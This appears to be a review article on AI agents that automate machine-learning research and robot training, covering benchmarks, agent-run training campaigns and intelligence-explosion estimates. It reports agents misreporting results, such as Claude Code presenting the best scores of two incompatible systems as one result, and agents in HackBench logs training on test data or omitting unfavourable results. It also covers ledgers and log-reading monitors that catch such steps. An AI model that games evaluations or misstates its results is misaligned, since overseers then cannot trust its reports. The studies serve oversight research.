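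Both rules learn a model of the environment and use it to plan a few steps ahead. Sygkounas and colleagues describe them as new combinations of known mechanisms rather than fundamentally new ways of learning. They attribute this partly to the limits of the language models, which have since improved. For now, the two searches show that released models can write learning rules that work and that one such rule can clearly beat the established algorithms on a particular task, but they don't show that any rule is better in general.

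### Many candidates or one expensive run

AutoRL's agents proposed three learning rules and adopted none of them, while POISE tried 63. A search such as POISE can tolerate bad ideas because a rule that collapses wastes only one small training run and still adds an entry to the archive.

For a single run that takes a lot of compute, GRPO is probably a safer choice than an untested rule. More than half of POISE's rules scored below GRPO, and the median was about a point lower. A search can discard the weak rules and keep the best one, but someone who has to commit to one untested rule should expect a result near the median.

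To test many candidates, a search needs small learners and short runs, and the winner may suit only those conditions. The winner is also the candidate most likely to have been lucky. A sensible approach would be to search on a small scale, retrain the few best rules with new seeds, and only then use one in a large run. POISE covers the first step.

### Problems from recent papers

In all the searches so far, people supplied a working training setup and the agents had to improve it. *ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) gave agents a more open task. It took the code of five research papers from 2025, removed each paper's proposed method, and kept the data, the evaluation and the older methods used for comparison. The agent had to invent its own method and beat the older ones. The five problems contain 39 sub-tasks, and each problem has one main sub-task.

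An agent using GPT-5 tried each problem three times, with 12 hours and 10 dollars of model calls per attempt. The table shows its score on the main sub-task as a share of the score of the paper's own method.

| Problem | Average of three attempts | Best attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Learning new classes without forgetting old ones | 0.40 | 0.94 |
| Splitting materials-science text into tokens | 0.17 | 0.49 |
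| Matching images and text | 0.63 | 0.96 |
| Explaining predictions from time series | 0.64 | 1.07 |
| Choosing which experience a reinforcement learner replays | 0.14 | 0.34 |

The agent produced a valid result on the main sub-task in 12 of 15 attempts, but completed only 26.5 per cent of all sub-tasks on average. It beat the older methods once, on time series. There, it scored higher than the paper's method on one of two measures (0.589 against 0.463) but lower than the older method on the other (0.525 against 0.573).

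The best attempts often look close to the published results because the older methods were already close. A reader who saw only the right-hand column would also overestimate what a single attempt is likely to achieve.

Garikaparthi and colleagues gave the best attempt on each problem another 12 hours and 10 dollars, but the agents spent most of this on retries and the extra time did not help. In other attempts, they told the agent the central idea of the paper's method. On the reinforcement-learning problem, the agent understood the idea and planned to train a model that would generate additional experience for the learner. The model never generated any, and the store for its output was empty at every checkpoint. The agent still predicted substantial improvement, but the policy ended with an average return of 71, compared with 4,102 for the paper's method. Garikaparthi and colleagues conclude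 that the agents had more trouble carrying out ideas than coming up with them.

The ideas were not very varied either. In more than 20 attempts at learning new classes, every method combined the same kind of small add-on network with a penalty for changing important weights, though the methods had different names. Compared with Li's result, this fits better with the suspicion that agents are merely tuning, perhaps because nobody had given these agents a list of alternatives.

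Many failures were mundane. One agent's training process crashed, and its log file stopped growing at 12:57. Over the next eight hours the agent checked the file at least six times, noticed the unchanged time and decided that the output was probably delayed. A script that checks whether a log is still growing would have caught the crash. Another agent launched three jobs in parallel, saw empty logs and cancelled them all after 52 minutes. A third tried to clean up duplicate processes with a command that would also have shut down the agent.

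Garikaparthi and colleagues also tested two commercial coding agents, with twice the time and money. Codex with GPT-5.2 completed 63 per cent of the sub-tasks and Claude Code with Opus 4.5 completed 43 per cent. All these models date from 2025, so the rates are probably much too low for current ones. The difference between the best attempt and the average attempt is worth measuring again with any new model, because an experimenter who can make only one attempt will usually get a result closer to the average.

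### A record that the agent does not control

In one of these attempts, Claude Code ran two incompatible versions of a method, one good at finding text for images and the other at finding images for text. It then reported the better score from each as a single result. Both scores were real measurements, and only the full record showed that no single system had achieved both. Garikaparthi and colleagues rejected the combined result. In an early attempt, an agent also copied data files left behind by previous attempts, so the researchers separated the working folders for the final experiments.

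In Wong's system, separate software called the control plane keeps the record instead of the agent. A language model proposes one change, and a worker program applies it and runs the training. The control plane checks that the change affects only permitted files, reads the score, and decides whether to keep the change. It then adds one entry to a ledger, whatever the outcome. Before each trial it writes a marker file, which it deletes when the trial ends. If the system crashes, the marker file remains, and the control plane must log the failure before another trial can begin.

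Wong ran 1,445 trials on six tasks, from simple classifiers to a version of Karpathy's setup. The control plane kept 236 changes, discarded 662 that brought no improvement, and recorded 547 failures. On Karpathy's setup, all 120 trials failed when the proposing model had no information about earlier trials, compared with 41 per cent when it had a summary of them. Wong does not attribute the difference to the summary, because the records do not show whether all the campaigns began from the same files.

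To see what a less careful log would lose, Wong ran two more campaigns that recorded only successful trials. The log omitted 13 of 20 trials in one campaign and all 30 in the other, leaving no record that the second campaign had run. These numbers follow directly from the failure rates of the two chosen campaigns, so they do not estimate how much research agents usually omit.

The ledger also revealed a fault that the scores would not have shown. Each entry contains a fingerprint of the files at the start of the trial. The fingerprints differed across 15 campaigns that should have started from the same code, because the reset between campaigns had failed and some had started with improvements left over from others. Wong repeated all 15. With a clean start, average best accuracy, measured as the area under the curve, was 0.899 without information about earlier trials and about 0.940 with it.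 With five repeats per condition, this is better evidence for the value of a shared record than AlphaLab's single campaign without a playbook.

However, the scripts that repeated the campaigns deleted the faulty ledgers. They ran outside the control plane, whose rule against deleting entries applies only to programs that go through it.

A complete record can also contain an invalid result. If an agent trains on the test data without touching any forbidden file, the score improves and the control plane keeps the change, so someone still has to read what the agent did.

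### Finding invalid results in long logs

In *Aligning Autoresearch*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models can do that reading. Their benchmark, HackBench, contains 169 logs of agents working on 13 machine-learning research tasks. Every log includes at least one step that makes the result invalid, such as leaving out unfavourable results or using test data in training. The median log has 264 commands, of which one is invalid. A model reads the log and has to name the invalid commands.

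Claude Opus 5 did best, with an average F1 score of 65 per cent. On average, 70 per cent of the commands it flagged as invalid were invalid, and it found 73 per cent of the invalid commands. Muse Wonder came second with an F1 score of 61 per cent. The other six models scored between 32 and 53 per cent, and GPT-5.6 Sol was the highest of them.

The test requires a model to name the exact command, which is harder than noticing that something is wrong, and a reviewer who looks at the right part of the log may not need that much detail. The test is easier in another respect, because every log contains an invalid step. This means it cannot show how often a model would raise a false alarm over a log without one. If most logs have no invalid step, false alarms could outnumber real finds even at a low rate, as with the video judges that reward failed attempts.

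Most of the examples are also artificial. Agents rarely cheated when their instructions explicitly forbade it, and when they did, they used only a few methods, so Li and colleagues had a model insert invalid steps into 128 of the logs. In the other 41, agents took the invalid steps themselves. GPT-5.6 Sol selected candidates for these 41 and people then checked them, so the natural examples may leave out the kinds of invalid step that this model tends to miss.

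## What automated experiments imply for AI research and for robots that learn skills

Leading AI companies want to automate their own research, and much of that research consists of running experiments. The argument that this would make AI progress much faster rests on four claims:

1. Models can run the experiments.
2. Experiments are held up mainly by the people who run them.
3. What works in small experiments also works in large models.
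4. The improved models are better experimenters, so each gain speeds up the next.

The argument holds only if all four are true. For example, if models can run experiments but most of the time goes to waiting for processors, automation saves researchers work without speeding up progress much.

### Two language models that agents trained

The best evidence that models can run experiments comes from two projects in which agents took over the further training of a language model for days or weeks.

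In *A-Evolve-Training* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2026), agents trained a 30-billion-parameter model for a public logic-puzzle competition. In each of four rounds, seven agents tried different changes to the same starting recipe, and an eighth ran the recipe unchanged to measure the noise. Another agent then wrote the search plan for the next round.

| Round | Internal test | Competition leaderboard |
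|---|---|---|
| Starting recipe | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 0.89 | 0.86 |

The best human entry scored 0.87, and the agents' model ranked eighth among roughly 4,000. In round 3, the agents raised the internal score sharply, mainly by improving on equation puzzles, but the leaderboard score barely moved. The planning agent then requested changes that might lower the internal score and raise the leaderboard score. Shi and colleagues regard this reversal as a discovery because the system changed what it counted as evidence.

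That claim is a little too strong. People had written and checked the starting recipe, which already scored 0.80. They had also given the planning agent fixed rules to trust the leaderboard over the internal test and to watch the gap between the two scores. The agents saw the leaderboard after every round, so they were selecting for the same score that the paper reports as its result.

In *Athanor*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran a cleaner experiment. They gave four Claude Opus 5.5 agents 104 hours and eight graphics processors each to turn a raw model, Qwen3-4B-Base, into a generally useful one. The agents could see their scores on six tests but did not know about six similar tests, which the researchers used only at the end.

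| Model | Tests the agents saw | Hidden tests |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 15.9 | 9.2 |
| The agents' model | 67.3 | 48.2 |
| The developer's instruction-following version | 66.5 | 47.9 |
| The developer's reasoning version | 80.5 | 63.0 |

The agents' model matched the developer's instruction-following version on average, but it was much better at multi-step household tasks in a text world and much worse at logic and mathematics. In a measurement with tighter limits on answer length, it trailed by about four points on both sets of tests, excluding the household tasks.

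The agents also diagnosed faults in training. One examined its model's cut-off answers and found that many were stuck repeating themselves. On five of the six tests, the evaluator always took the most likely next token, which led to loops. GRPO was training on randomly sampled answers, which rarely loop, so it could not correct the fault. The agent changed the code so that about a quarter of the training answers also took the most likely token at every step. A looping answer then received no reward, and it got a negative advantage whenever another answer in its group scored. Loops on the validation questions fell from 86 to 18. The model's overall score rose from 49.7 to 57.3, though the agent had also rebuilt the set of training problems.

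However, people had chosen the goal and the tests, built an evaluator that the agents could not alter, assembled 447 public data sets, and supplied working code for fine-tuning, GRPO and merging models. Much of the public data came from stronger models. Arguably, the hard part of research is deciding what to measure, and the agents only searched after people had done this for them. When software can score the goal, people seem able to do this work once and reuse it for many campaigns, so it needn't slow down each experiment. This seems much less true of goals that software can't score.

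The agents' ideas were also narrow. Within an hour, all four had chosen the same public collection of reasoning examples as their main training data, and none ever compared it with another collection under equal conditions. They also hardly cooperated at first. After almost 16 hours, the operator told them that the team's best model would count as the result, and 56 seconds later an agent fetched a teammate's model. From hour 21, every new best score came from combining the work of several agents. Zhou and colleagues count the operator's message as a rule of the campaign, not as research advice, but the message probably mattered a lot.

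### The arithmetic of a partly automated experiment

Suppose an experiment takes 100 hours. For 40 of them it waits while a person reads results, decides what to do and repairs faults, and the other 60 go into training and evaluation. If a model does the person's part in no time, the experiment takes 60 hours. In general,

speed-up = 1 / (1 − share of the elapsed time removed),

so removing 40 per cent gives 1 / 0.6, or 1.67. A model that needs a tenth of the person's time brings the total to 64 hours, for a speed-up of 1.56. Automating 40 per cent of the person's work is a different matter. It removes only 16 of the 100 hours and gives 1.19. A tenfold speed-up would require removing 90 per cent of the elapsed time, which is impossible here without faster training.

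In Athanor, the agents were working for about 9 per cent of the time and waiting for jobs for 87 per cent, so even infinitely fast agents would have shortened the campaign by less than a tenth. Processor time accounted for about 10,800 dollars of the 11,800-dollar cost, and the agents' own model calls for the rest.

By these figures, a faster agent would add little, but replacing a person with an agent can still save a lot of time. A typical GRPO job in the campaign took 1.6 hours and a full evaluation 26 minutes, so a result arrived about two hours after launch. An agent that reacts immediately can run twelve such experiments in sequence every day. A person who works from nine to five can launch five, at nine, eleven, one, three and five o'clock, so automation would be 2.4 times as fast. If a training run took three weeks, automation would save at most one night per run, or about 3 per cent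 of the time.

Even that gain requires free processors. In Athanor, jobs occupied the processors 93 per cent of the time. If a laboratory's researchers already keep its processors this busy by running experiments in parallel, more supervision mainly adds jobs to the queue.

The best answer to the compute objection is that a good experimenter gets more out of each processor-hour, because it can stop hopeless runs early and catch a broken grader before the learner has trained on it for days. In the sweeps that Zhao and colleagues replayed, language-model forecasts cut the training needed by a third or more for pretraining but did not reduce it for reinforcement learning. The answer therefore has some support, but that support is weakest for reinforcement-learning experiments.

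### Carrying results over to larger models

A laboratory can also save compute by running smaller experiments, but the results sometimes don't hold at full size. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) points out that the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, brings large gains at high training compute and relatively small ones at low compute. An agent that tested it only on tiny models might have dropped it. Conversely, the learning rules that POISE evolved on a small model could turn out to help less on larger ones.

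Researchers have ways to predict large training runs from small ones, and Chan and colleagues think better methods could plausibly follow. They consider the evidence mixed. Based on the limited data available, software-driven acceleration is impossible if useful experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs, but nobody knows whether they must.

Neither of the agent-run training projects settles this. Zhou and colleagues used only one model, with 4 billion parameters, and did not try the recipe on a larger one. Shi and colleagues also ran their system on models of 120 and 550 billion parameters, but had no human results at those sizes for comparison. They claim only that the process ran to completion.

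The experiments at 30 billion parameters show why model size matters to an automated experimenter. An agent can average out noise on a tiny model by repeating a run a few times, but each repeat at 30 billion parameters is another large training run. Even a laboratory that searches on small models has to wait for large-scale compute to confirm its findings.

### How gains might feed back

Neither project turned its improved models into better experimenters. The 4-billion-parameter model that Athanor produced could not replace Claude Opus 5.5 as a researcher. At the leading AI companies, however, new models do help develop their successors, which is the situation Chan and colleagues examine.

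They define an intelligence explosion as a dramatic acceleration of AI progress, driven by AI, that compresses years of advances into months or less. Their authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and staff of OpenAI and Anthropic. They focus on software because a company can use a better model almost immediately, while better chips take years to manufacture. In their account, AI systems enlarge the effective research workforce, which then builds better AI systems that enlarge it further.

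The automated workforce could be very large. They estimate that OpenAI's computers can generate about 10 trillion tokens a day and that a day of expert research takes about 500,000, which gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers. They say the figure could be off by a factor of ten either way, and they assume that expert-level systems would cost no more to run than today's. These researchers would still have to share the processors they use to test their ideas.

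Diminishing returns are the main reason to doubt that such a loop would speed up. The easy ideas go first, and later ones take more work. Chan and colleagues model the balance with two quantities: λ, which measures how strongly extra research labour raises progress, and β, which measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If AI does all the research and its effective labour grows in proportion to software quality A, then

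growth rate of A = c × A^(λ − β),

where c is a constant. Progress accelerates if λ is larger than β, or equivalently if their ratio r is above 1.

They take λ as 1.40 and β as 1.01, the averages of Ho and Whitfill's estimates for three areas of AI research. Each doubling of software quality then takes 76 per cent as long as the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, nine take about 17 months, by which time progress is more than ten times as fast as at the start. If λ equalled β, every doubling would take 4.5 months, and nine would take about 40 months.

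The result is therefore very sensitive to r, which researchers know only roughly. The central estimates for the three areas lie between 1.2 and 1.9, but in two of them the 90 per cent range includes values below 1. The calculation also assumes full automation from the start and leaves out limits on compute and data. Chan and colleagues acknowledge these gaps, and also list tasks that may be hard to automate and training runs that take months. They add that the past data come from years of fast growth in compute, which may have inflated the estimates of r.

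They think an intelligence explosion is possible, but call the evidence preliminary. They expect AI to automate most AI research within a few years and say people should take seriously the possibility of full automation in that time. They think current productivity gains are below the level needed for an explosion, though newer systems are probably getting close. They worry that an explosion could outpace society's ability to adapt, weaken human control over AI and erode checks on power, and they want governments to require companies to report how far they have automated their research. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), however, finds researchers divided on whether such an explosion is possible.

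Athanor is a small example of diminishing returns. The agents' score reached 60 within the first day, then rose by only about seven points over the next three days. The last six points cost about $8,000. This may be partly because all the later models were built on the data chosen in the first hour, so a more varied team might have kept improving for longer.

### Conflicting evidence on pace

The evaluator METR measures models by their time horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) defines this as the time people with the relevant expertise typically need for tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. In a November 2026 post on how well models can do AI research, METR reports that the horizon on its mostly software tasks is doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models now have horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. On METR's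 coding and optimisation tasks, models usually match or beat the skilled people it tested.

Three months of full-time work is about 500 hours, or 4.2 doublings from 27 hours. At the current rate, models would reach 500 hours in about 15 months, in early 2028. This fits Chan and colleagues' tentative forecast that AI will automate months-long research projects by mid-2028.

By contrast, Google DeepMind's figures for October 2026 showed no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's report *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. The company's internal index of model capability had risen at a steady rate, and a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of code changes.

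Much of this conflict comes from differences in what each organisation measured. METR's tasks are self-contained, and a model meets the threshold by succeeding half the time. A company also has to choose the tasks, find the failures, and wait for training runs. If the 12 per cent of code changes that needed no person took no time, and everything else took as long as before, the work would go only 1.14 times as fast. Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures, in which the share of research work that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1 to 26 per cent between March and August 2026. On the same assumptions, the 26 per cent share would also give a modest speedup, of 1.35 times. Both calculations leave out the time AI saves on work people still direct, so the true effect could be larger.

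Google DeepMind's report is harder to reconcile with a remark by the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu. In a late November interview, which The News International reported in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, he called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains. This could be true even if progress has not sped up, since ideas may be getting harder to find and progress might have slowed without the help.

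But the October report attributed the above-trend score of one model, Gemini 4 Argon, to more compute and organisational investment. If Kavukcuoglu meant the same gains, the two explanations compete. Choosing between them would require a comparison with teams working without AI, which a steady index doesn't provide.

### Agents that ran reinforcement learning on real robots

For robots, whether a machine can improve by practising with little help matters more than how fast research goes. Three projects from 2026 tried this kind of practice on real robot arms.

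*Find Something You Can't Do* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes FIND, in which GPT-5.6 Terra picks out the tasks that are possible in the current tabletop scene and judges each attempt from pictures taken before and after. Software favours tasks on which the robot has recently had low success. The robot's pretrained policy stays fixed, and reinforcement learning trains a small network that corrects its movements.

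*From Pretraining to Proficiency* (Su, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes PARTS, which also trains corrections, but only for the steps where the policy usually fails. Coding agents based on Claude Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra write programs that switch the corrections on, check for success and determine when to reset.

In *ENPIRE* by Xiao, Xie and colleagues (2026), coding agents do more of the research. They read papers, run the robot and change its training code, which can use reinforcement learning, imitation or both. Up to eight agents, each with its own two-armed robot, share their code.

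| Project and task | Success before | Success after | Robot time |
|---|---|---|---|
| FIND, eight tabletop tasks | 55% | 71.9% | 6 hours for 456 episodes in one run |
| PARTS, moving a cable to another socket | 50% | 95% | 29 minutes |
| PARTS, sorting ten LEGO bricks | 54% of bricks | 82% of bricks | 17 minutes |
| ENPIRE, inserting pins | not stated | nearly 100%, with retries | over 1.5 hours with one robot, 40 minutes with eight |

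The FIND result is the most solid because it averages five training runs, in each of which people judged 20 attempts per task. In the six-hour run, people had to rearrange the scene 30 times, or about once every 12 minutes. In 21 cases the robot had dropped an object in an awkward position, in seven it had left objects where it could not separate them, and in two an object was out of reach. The longest stretch without help was 48 minutes.

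The PARTS results come from 20 test episodes per task. The reported times include practice but not resets or pauses for updates. On a third task, putting earbuds into their case, people checked the success verdicts because a properly seated earbud looks the same on camera as one resting on the case. They also had to pull seated earbuds back out. For the two-armed robot, Su and colleagues report overall success rates of 32 per cent before training and 61 per cent after. These figures seem to average the LEGO score with the earbud success rates, which were 10 per cent before training and 40 per cent after.

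ENPIRE's headline success rate of 99 per cent allows eight retries per attempt. A policy that succeeded on only 44 per cent of single tries would also reach 99 per cent over eight independent tries. Xiao and colleagues reasonably argue that recovering from a failure is part of the skill, but the 99 per cent figure is a poor measure of precision. People had also helped the agents build the success checks and resets before the unsupervised part began.

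In FIND and PARTS, the robots improved skills they already had, so neither result shows that an agent could teach a robot a skill from scratch. Fang and colleagues assume that the policy already succeeds at each task some of the time, and they choose tasks from a fixed list. In PARTS, the steps selected for practice already succeeded more than a quarter of the time.

### Why physical practice is slower

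*Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) describes the basic difference between software and robotics. A coding agent can read the state of its program and run a test, but a robot has no file that lists where everything is and no built-in way to tell whether a movement worked.

Time is the most obvious limit. At FIND's rate of 76 episodes an hour, a single robot would need a year and a half of non-stop practice to collect the million episodes that *Game On* started from. At FIND's rate of human intervention, people would also have to rearrange the scene about 66,000 times. SIMA 2 could practise in a game, where software can restart an episode.

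Adding robots speeds up experiments, but less than proportionally. With eight robots instead of one, ENPIRE's agents solved Push-T, which requires pushing a T-shaped block into position, in about two hours instead of five. This was about 2.5 times as fast but used more than three times as many robot-hours. The agents spent more time reading one another's work, so each robot sat idle for longer, and token use grew faster than the number of robots.

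Every attempt also wears out the machine. Telrandhe and Sharma (2026), in *Practice Is Not Free*, propose that a robot should choose what to practise by

value = gain in skill − (a × seconds + b × joint travel + c × human interventions),

where a, b and c express how much the owner cares about each cost, and joint travel stands in for wear. They have not yet tested this rule on a learning robot. So far they have measured the costs for a homemade arm with fixed policies that moves a cube into a tray and back. In its first session of eleven attempts, failures took up 56 per cent of the time the policies were running. One reason is that a failed attempt often ran to the limit of 48 seconds, while a successful one took 18 to 40.

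Resets may be a bigger obstacle than perception. *Embodied First Exam* (2026) tested coding agents on simulated robots. On 391 hard tasks, the strongest agent succeeded 77 per cent of the time with privileges such as unlimited resets and exact object positions, and 30 per cent of the time without them. Unlimited resets closed more of that gap than exact object positions did. FIND partly avoids resets by using pairs of tasks that undo each other, such as opening and closing a drawer, but many useful tasks, such as cutting a zip tie, can't be undone.

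Rewards are uncertain too. GPT-5.6 Terra judged all 100 of FIND's test pairs correctly, but a judge that is wrong 3 per cent of the time would still judge 100 pairs correctly about one time in twenty. When a new skill rarely succeeds, even a 3 per cent error rate could make most of the rewards false.

An agent can avoid many of these problems by practicing in a simulator, but then the simulator has to be right. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) describes HARBOR, in which agents write the reward, the simulated task and the training code. On four real-robot tasks with ten trials each, policies trained in three simulators succeeded four to nine times per task, while those trained in a fourth succeeded at most twice. HARBOR's developers attribute the fourth simulator's poor results mainly to HARBOR's difficulty in finding physics settings that gave stable control there. In ENPIRE, all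 three coding agents that Xiao and colleagues compared solved Push-T in simulation, but two failed on the real robot.
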